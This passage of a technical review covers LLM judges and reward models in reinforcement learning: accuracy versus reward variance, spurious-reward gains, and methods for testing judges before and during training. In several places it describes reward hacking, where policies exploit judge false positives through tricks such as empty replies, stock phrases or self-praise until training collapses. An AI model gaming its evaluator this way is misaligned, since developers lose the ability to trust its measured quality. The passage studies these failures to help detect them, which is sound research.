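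This can't be the whole explanation. A critique that comes after the verdict can't change it, so a judge that gives its verdict first should do about as well as one that gives only a verdict. But with the weaker judge, policies trained on verdict-first judgements scored a further 1.0 points higher on average than policies trained on bare verdicts. The two prompts differ only in whether they ask for an explanation afterwards, so either that request affects the verdict or the one-point difference is within the range of chance in these experiments. The verdict-first judge also produced more ties than the critique-first one in all four settings with the weaker judge, which is another reason to doubt that ties decide the outcome.

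Putting the whole rubric into one call was cheaper but generally worse. It lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings and won 6 of 16 comparisons. The weaker judge became more lenient, especially on criteria early or in the middle of the list. On scientific questions, it gave every response in the group the same reward a quarter to a third of the time.

The choice of format could matter as much as the choice of judge. In the standard format, policies trained with the stronger judge scored 1.1 points higher on average than those trained with the weaker judge. When the judge gave its verdict first, they scored 0.7 points lower, mostly because of one scientific test. The lower score is more surprising because the grader belongs to the same family as the stronger judge, so any bias should have favoured that judge's policies.

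Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparisons with a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as both policy and judge. Marks gave better results on three of four tests. Verdict-first also did better than critique-first on three tests, but was 3.5 points worse on the fourth. These figures come from each run's best checkpoint, which makes small differences harder to trust.

All these effects are small compared with the gains from using the judges to select answers. In separate tests with fixed policies, picking the best of four answers raised the grader's score by 7.8 points on average, and picking the best of 40 raised it by 17.2. The judges were given the same rubric as the grader, so this is a favourable case. They were less reliable on unfinished answers. When gpt-oss-20b picked the best of four partial answers at each step for a Llama model to continue, the model's score on scientific questions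 dropped from 55.1 to 40.5.

### An accurate judge that teaches slowly

A judge's accuracy is the share of response pairs it ranks correctly, regardless of how far apart it scores the two responses. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that the size of these score gaps can determine how fast a policy learns.

Suppose a policy gives good, fair and poor answers to a prompt equally often, and very rarely writes gibberish. Judge A ranks all four kinds of output correctly, but gives the first three nearly the same score and gibberish a far lower one. Judge B confuses fair answers with poor ones, but ranks the other five of the six possible pairs correctly.

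| Answer | True quality | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1.0 | 0.98 | 0.9 |
| Fair | 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.1 |
| Poor | 0.0 | 0.94 | 0.3 |
| Gibberish (almost never) | below 0 | 0 | 0 |

In plain reinforcement learning, each answer's probability changes in proportion to the distance between its reward and the average. If we treat the three likely answers as separate options, the average true quality at first rises at the rate

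(1/9) × sum of (true quality − 0.5) × (judge's score − average score)

The sum is 0.02 for judge A and 0.30 for judge B, so judge B improves the policy 15 times as fast even though it is less accurate. Both judges rank the excellent answer first, so training with either would eventually teach the policy to give that answer, but a developer with a fixed budget would probably stop long before training with judge A had finished.

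Razin and colleagues call the relevant quantity *reward variance*, the variance of a judge's scores over the answers a policy is likely to give. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

(reward variance)^(−1/3)

Cutting the variance to a thousandth therefore makes the minimum time ten times as long. This holds for both the true reward and the judge's reward, however accurate the judge is. The variance also depends on the policy. If the policy had written gibberish half of the time, judge A would have been an excellent choice for the start of training.

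They tested this with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and treated the scores of a strong reward model as the truth. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of data, ranging from pairs of the policy's own answers to pairs written by other models. A sixth was an altered copy of the strong reward model that kept every ranking correct but gave answers scores that were closer together. All used the same scale, because multiplying every score by ten would otherwise have raised the variance a hundredfold.

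| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy, policy's answers | Accuracy, other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All training pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| The truth | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| The truth, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

Training on a squeezed version of the true reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on an imperfect reward model even worked better than training on the true reward itself. This advantage faded with longer training, because under imperfect reward models the true reward levelled off sooner and could decline through reward hacking.

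After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The negative correlation needs care because it rests on six reward models, one of which, the squeezed truth, combines perfect accuracy with low variance by design. Variance and accuracy on the policy's answers ranked the five ordinary models identically, so their effects can't be separated within that group. Accuracy on other models' answers ranked the five in roughly the opposite order. Ordinary benchmarks use such answers, so a developer who relied on one could well have picked the model that produced the smallest gain of the five. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

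High variance does not help without some accuracy. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the one with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest variance for every policy. It produced the largest rise in its own reward but not in the true reward. The best of the four models varied by policy.

GRPO, however, divides by the standard deviation, which restores squeezed scores to full size. In the example with three answers, judge A's advantages become +1.22, 0 and −1.22, and training with judge A is then about 1.4 times as fast as with judge B. Narrow margins are still a problem, because they make training slow without the division and, as with nearly equal answers, noisy with it. Best-of-n avoids both problems if the ranking is perfect, since it depends only on which answer comes first, and Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal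 there.

### Progress from coin tosses

The most awkward result for anyone who thinks that accuracy matters is that a policy can improve with a judge that has none. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with GRPO and several kinds of reward. One of them was a coin toss, which gave each answer a 1 or a 0 regardless of its content. Its J is zero, so the theory of random errors predicts aimless drift. These are the gains on MATH-500, from a starting accuracy of 49.4%:

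| Reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | +29.1 |
| Agreement with the model's own majority vote | +27.1 |
| Agreement with a wrong answer | +24.1 |
| Coin toss | +21.4 |
| Answer in a box | +13.8 |

Other models did not respond like this. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse with such rewards.

Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math often writes a Python program as part of its reasoning, although it can't run the program. It did so in 65% of its answers before training, and in over 90% after training with any of the uninformative rewards. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. This suggests that training helped mostly by making the model write code more often. But the increase in code use alone accounts for only part of the gain. If both success rates had stayed the same, a rise from 65% to 90% in the share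 of answers with code would have added about 8 points to accuracy, and a rise to 100% would have added less than 12.

In the revised version of the paper, Shao and colleagues use GRPO's clipping rule to explain why random rewards favour one habit over another. The rule stops reinforcing or discouraging a token once its probability has changed by a set proportion, for example 20%. A token with a probability of 0.95 can't rise by 20%, so the rule never limits its increase, but it does limit its decrease, at 0.76. A token with a probability of 0.02 is limited in both directions, at 0.024 and 0.016. Random rewards push probabilities up as often as down, so on balance behaviour that was already likely becomes more likely, including Qwen2.5-Math's habit of writing code.

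*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this. According to Gupta and Joshi, it finds the clipping bias too small to provide a learning signal, reports gains in models outside the Qwen family, and attributes those gains to the strength of the starting model. According to the paper, clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the policy's output is.

Another possible explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems in training. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It completed the remaining text word for word in 54.6% of cases and correctly answered 53.6% of the problems. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer set of problems, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%.

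Wu and colleagues then generated long arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. On these, correct rewards brought steady improvement, random rewards made training unstable without a reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model. The original experiments partly fit this pattern. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, random rewards had added 10.2 points and correct rewards 15.3. On the 2025 competition, whose problems are newer than the model, no rewards except correct ones added more than 4.5 points.

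Memorised problems can't be the only factor, however. Long arithmetic is a different skill from competition mathematics, and a model may have no underused behaviour that would help with it. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) also found an effect when it trained an OLMo 2 model with random rewards on strings of random tokens, which the model could not have memorised beforehand. The results differed sharply depending on whether the string came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, and Qwen and Llama models showed the same pattern. The instruction seems to trigger mathematical behaviour, which some of the random updates then strengthen by chance.

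Part of the gain may only be recovery of performance the model already had. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models do much worse on MATH-500 with the official chat format than without it. Training with random rewards largely brought Qwen2.5-Math up to the level it could already reach without the format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a related criticism of several reinforcement learning papers, including this one. They argue that if training is supposed to improve reasoning, the trained model should at least beat the untrained one given a few worked examples in its prompt, which require no training.

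These explanations are compatible, and each probably accounts for some of the 21.4 points. Training with a coin toss as the judge gains 21.4 points and training with a perfect checker gains 29.1. Whichever explanation matters most, correct verdicts account for at most 7.7 points of the improvement over the untrained model, and two reasonable judges can differ only within that range. A comparison on such a model and test could easily make a large gap in the judges' accuracy look unimportant. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model.

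## How can a judge be tested before and during training?

The most direct way to compare judges is to train a policy with each, but few developers have the compute to do that for every candidate. They need a test that takes less compute and that they can run before training and repeat during it. A fixed set of labelled answers isn't enough, because the policy changes during training and the judge has to grade its current answers.

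### One judge, weaker and stronger writers

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, measured how a judge's accuracy depends on which model wrote the answer. They had 15 language models solve problems and then judge solutions from all 15 without an answer key. On the mathematics problems, Qwen2.5 72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3 32B, which is the drop mentioned earlier. Harder problems don't explain the drop, since this comparison used only problems that every model had got wrong at least once. The mistakes themselves differ, in that a weak model often contradicts itself, while a strong one may overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from there.

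J can't be higher than the share of wrong answers that a judge rejects, so for Qwen3's solutions it was at most 0.17. A developer who looked only at the accepted answers could easily miss this, because a stronger model's accepted answers can contain fewer errors even when the judge rejects few of its wrong ones. Suppose that the weaker model is right 50% of the time and the stronger one 85%, and that the judge accepts every right answer. Filtering then cuts the share of wrong answers from 50% to 24% for the weaker model, but only from 15% to 13% for the stronger one.

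A problem's difficulty mainly affects how often judges reject right answers. Gupta and Joshi report that judges rejected 49% of the right answers to the hardest quarter of the problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. Zhou and colleagues found that judges often solve the problem themselves and compare results. On hard problems, the judge's own solution contained a mistake in 39% of the wrongful rejections.

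Testing a judge on different models only approximates testing it on one policy at different stages of training, and there are few direct measurements. Gupta and Joshi mention a reward model for reasoning steps that lost accuracy as reinforcement learning went on. They also describe a set of faulty program tests whose false positives did not become more common over 800 steps. In Mahmoud and colleagues' rubric experiments, the weak judge's errors grew, but the strong judge's did not. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of judges for robot policies, warns that a judge can agree with people on ordinary behaviour and still fail on the behaviour that training produces. Judges don't always become less accurate during training, but a developer has to test the judge again to rule this out.

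### A worked example

The test should sample answers from the current policy and have the judge score them, with the same sampling settings and judge instructions as in training. It needs several answers per prompt to measure recovery and tie rates as well as errors.

The answers then need trusted labels. If a stronger model provides them, the test measures how closely the judge agrees with that model. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) cautions that such agreement doesn't establish that either judge is correct. Human labels are better but expensive.

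Suppose that a developer is training a policy on medical questions and samples eight answers to each of 50 prompts. Doctors label the 400 answers, and the judge's verdicts compare with theirs as follows:

| Questions | Good answers rejected | Bad answers accepted | J | 95% interval for the false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General advice, 35 prompts | 6 of 180 (3%) | 10 of 100 (10%) | 0.87 | 4% to 21% |
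| Drug doses, 15 prompts | 18 of 60 (30%) | 22 of 60 (37%) | 0.33 | 20% to 57% |
| All, 50 prompts | 24 of 240 (10%) | 32 of 160 (20%) | 0.70 | 12% to 30% |

The judge is much worse on drug doses, where a bad answer could do the most harm, even though its overall J of 0.70 looks usable.

If the 160 bad answers were independent, the Wilson formula, a standard way to calculate an interval for a proportion, would give 15% to 27% for the overall false positive rate. But if one bad answer to a prompt fools the judge, another probably will too. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's errors on answers to the same prompt, and there are m bad answers per prompt, then n answers carry as much information as

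n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The intervals in the table borrow the correlation of 0.53 that Gupta and Joshi cite for a mathematics checker. With an average of 3.2 bad answers per prompt, the 160 answers are worth about 74. Doubling the number of prompts would raise this to 148, while doubling the number of answers per prompt would raise it only to 83. A second test of the original size, later in training, would probably detect a rise in the false positive rate from 20% to 40%, but not one from 20% to 25%.

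If the policy uses a trick in 0.3% of its answers, there is a 30% chance that the trick won't appear among the 400, so the developer should also test the judge directly on empty replies, single symbols and stock phrases. Gupta and Joshi report that, as judges, Llama 3 70B accepted such replies 81% of the time on average and GPT-4o 15%.

### What an overall score hides

Many evaluations combine both kinds of error into one number. A common choice is F1, the harmonic mean of the share of accepted answers that are good and the share of good answers that the judge accepts. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) used F1 to compare eight judges on 624 pairs of a claim and its cited source. The judges decided whether each source was relevant and whether it supported the claim.

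In judging whether claims were supported, GPT-5.4-mini had an F1 of 0.671 and gpt-oss-120b had 0.649, a difference well within the margin of error. But GPT-5.4-mini rejected 18% of the supported claims, while gpt-oss-120b rejected 47%. Since 18.4% of all claims were supported, GPT-5.4-mini must have accepted about 14% of the unsupported claims and gpt-oss-120b about 2%. GPT-5.4-mini would therefore give a stronger reward signal, with a J of about 0.68 against 0.51, but it would also give a policy more false positives to exploit.

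The overall score also doesn't show how judges do on difficult cases. Six language models gave verdicts on 1,248 decisions, and a person then reviewed them all to produce the labels, concentrating on the 378 on which the models disagreed. On relevance, Claude Sonnet 4.6's F1 fell from 0.700 on the full set to 0.420 on the disputed decisions, while GPT-5-mini's fell only from 0.908 to 0.832. On support, Claude Opus 4.6 led on the full set, but GPT-5.4-mini led on the disputed decisions. Some of these changes may reflect a different mix of good and bad citations, which affects F1 even if the error rates stay the same, so it is safer to report both error rates separately for the disputed cases.

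### Asking the judge again

A single verdict doesn't show whether the judge would give the same verdict again. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini compare two good answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts differed from its majority verdict on the same question. The rate was 23.6% for about half of the questions and 2.9% for the rest. Yagubyan shuffled the order of the answers, so some of these reversals probably come from a preference for one position.

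A single verdict matched the majority of all 50 verdicts about 87% of the time. It took about three verdicts to reach 90% and 11 to reach 95%. For the less stable half of the questions, it took 15 to reach 90%, and 50 were too few to reach 95%. These numbers are a rough guide at best, because they come from only 29 questions and two older judges from one company.

Making the judge always choose its most probable output reduces variation between repeated verdicts but doesn't eliminate it. In Yagubyan's test, it cut the rate of minority verdicts to 2.8% for one judge and 7.9% for the other. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) ran Gemini 2.5 Pro this way ten times on each of 50 comparisons and found an average flip rate of 6.4%. The verdicts differed on only ten of the comparisons, so a developer can save money by repeating every judgement a few times and adding more calls only where the verdicts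 differ.

Repeating a judge's calls reduces only the errors that vary from call to call. Suppose a judge gives the right verdict 80% of the time on one answer and 30% on another. The majority of 11 calls is right 99% of the time for the first answer and 8% for the second. A majority vote can therefore increase the average reward for an exploit, since one that succeeds on 70% of single calls succeeds on 92% of 11-call majorities. Averaging the verdicts into a fractional reward reduces the noise without this side effect, because the exploit's average reward stays at 0.7.

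Repeated calls also share any errors caused by the judge's instructions. When Yagubyan reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases.

### Asking several judges

A panel of different models could in principle correct errors that one model always makes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this with nine models from seven companies. The models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, for 1,000 sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people.

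The formula from the worked example also applies with judges in place of answers. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of φ, the judges are equivalent to k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent ones. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this number above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

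The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 67.5% for its average member and 71.8% for its best. Judges with the same error rates but independent errors would have reached about 94%. On RewardBench, the panel scored 92.7%, below its best member's 95.5%. A panel protects a developer from choosing a poor judge, but a developer with enough labels to identify the best judge may do better with that judge alone.

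Choosing models from different companies helped little, since each of the three most strongly correlated pairs joined models from two companies. Giving better judges more weight, or estimating each judge's errors from the votes, closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the sentence pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of those, so developers who have people check only the disputed verdicts would miss these errors. People often disagree about such sentences too, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings. But on RewardBench, where the labels are less open to dispute, the nine judges still gave only as much information as two independent ones.

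### Giving the judge more to read

Judges share some errors because they all lack the same information. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, describe a user who asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system replied that the passages it had found didn't include the cost, although one gave a price per square foot. A judge that saw only the reply found nothing wrong in three attempts, but flagged the error once it could read the passages.

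They then gave 1,100 claims to three judges whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17. J was between 0.13 and 0.17 without the source documents and between 0.55 and 0.59 with them, so the cheapest judge with the documents was far better than the most expensive one without them. In another test, a judge given only the most relevant 11% of the source kept 98% of its ability to find errors.

A reference answer is a less reliable substitute for the source text. On questions with one correct answer, it raised J from 0.29 to 0.84, compared with 0.70 for the supporting text. On news summaries, J was 0.54 with the article, 0.24 with the article and a good reference summary, and 0.10 with the reference alone. The judge often flagged correct sentences, probably because the reference summary didn't mention the same facts.

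Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, found references more useful for open-ended requests. Eleven open models judged which of two answers was better, using a third answer, by GPT-4o, as a reference. The reference raised average accuracy over five datasets from 73.7% to 79.1%, and accuracy also rose on the summarisation dataset. One possible reason for the different result is that these judges compared two answers, so a tendency to fault anything missing from the reference would count against both. Accuracy was only 74.0% with an older prompt that included the reference but barely explained how to use it.

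Shi and colleagues also tested the references in training. Two models, with seven and eight billion parameters, first learned to imitate reference answers by DeepSeek-V3. They then judged their own answers and trained on the resulting preferences with DPO. Models that judged with the references scored 2.3 to 5.6 points higher on two chat benchmarks than models that judged without them. The smallest gain is within the margin of error, and language models also did the final scoring, but scores were higher with the references in all four comparisons.

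### A second curve during training

During training, the developer should plot the training reward alongside a trusted score for the policy's answers to held-out prompts. With the training reward alone, the developer can't distinguish the delays, plateaus and collapses that Egashira and colleagues observed.

The error rates from the first test make the comparison more precise. If those rates stay constant, the judge's average verdict should equal F + J × the true success rate. In the medical example, 60% of the answers were good and the judge accepted 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.6, or 62%. If the true success rate rises to 70%, the judge should accept 69%. If it accepts 85% instead, its error rates have changed and the developer needs to label a new sample.

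When Mahmoud and colleagues trained with a weak judge, the score from their panel of frontier models peaked midway through training, while the training reward was highest at or near the end and so gave no reason to stop. They also found a cheaper signal that needs no trusted judge. They put the rubric into the policy's instructions, sampled ten answers to each prompt, and measured how probable the policy found those answers with and without the rubric:

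gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with it

The gap approaches zero as the policy learns to answer the same way without the rubric as with it. In all four runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. But the gap doesn't show whether the rubric is well designed, because it measures only how well the policy has learned the rubric it was given.

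Someone should also read a sample of the answers, since a trusted judge can miss the same problems as the training judge. An automated reader may help. Gupta and Joshi report that an auditing agent that could not see the judge flagged all six hacked runs in the experiments with planted bonuses for features such as self-praise.

### What to report, and which remedies have been tried in training

Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol because few studies describe their judges well enough for others to reproduce the errors. Its main items are:

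| Subject | What to report |
|---|---|
| Judge | Exact version and settings, and separately the grader used for the final evaluation |
| Errors | Both error rates, or J with an interval, on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training; results of deliberate attempts to fool the judge |
| Training | A trusted score beside the training reward; the best and final checkpoints; success in one and in several attempts; variation between runs |
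| Evaluation | More than one family of models; a comparison with random rewards; test problems newer than the model; results by category |
| Data | Checked reference labels, and the judge's verdicts released for others to examine |

For training without labels, another useful measure is the share of rewards that are correct, since this can differ greatly from the share of majority answers that are correct.

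The evidence that remedies work inside training is uneven:

| Remedy | Errors it can reduce | Evidence from training |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated verdicts | Random | DeepSeek judged each pair four times to train its reward model, but reported no comparison with single verdicts |
| Panel of judges | Those the members don't share | A majority of five did not prevent the lost capitals in Yue and Vance's experiments |
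| Reference answer | Those due to missing knowledge | Gains in preference training and with rubric rewards |
| Second check of rejected answers | False negatives | Gains of two to three points in mathematics |
| Corrected updates | Random, with known rates | Mixed gains, and no consistent help with wrong labels |
| Trusted grader on some answers or steps | Exploitable | Prevented collapse when used often enough |
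| Retraining the judge on known tricks | Exploitable, if the trick is known | Prevented all eight collapses in one set of experiments |

In a study that Gupta and Joshi review, retraining the judge cut the average number of false positives during GRPO from 655 to 42 over ten runs, but a new search still found tricks that fooled the retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time. Only seven of the 58 studies in their survey tested a defence against exploitable errors during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models. Gupta and Joshi found no remedy shown to work against random, systematic and exploitable errors together.
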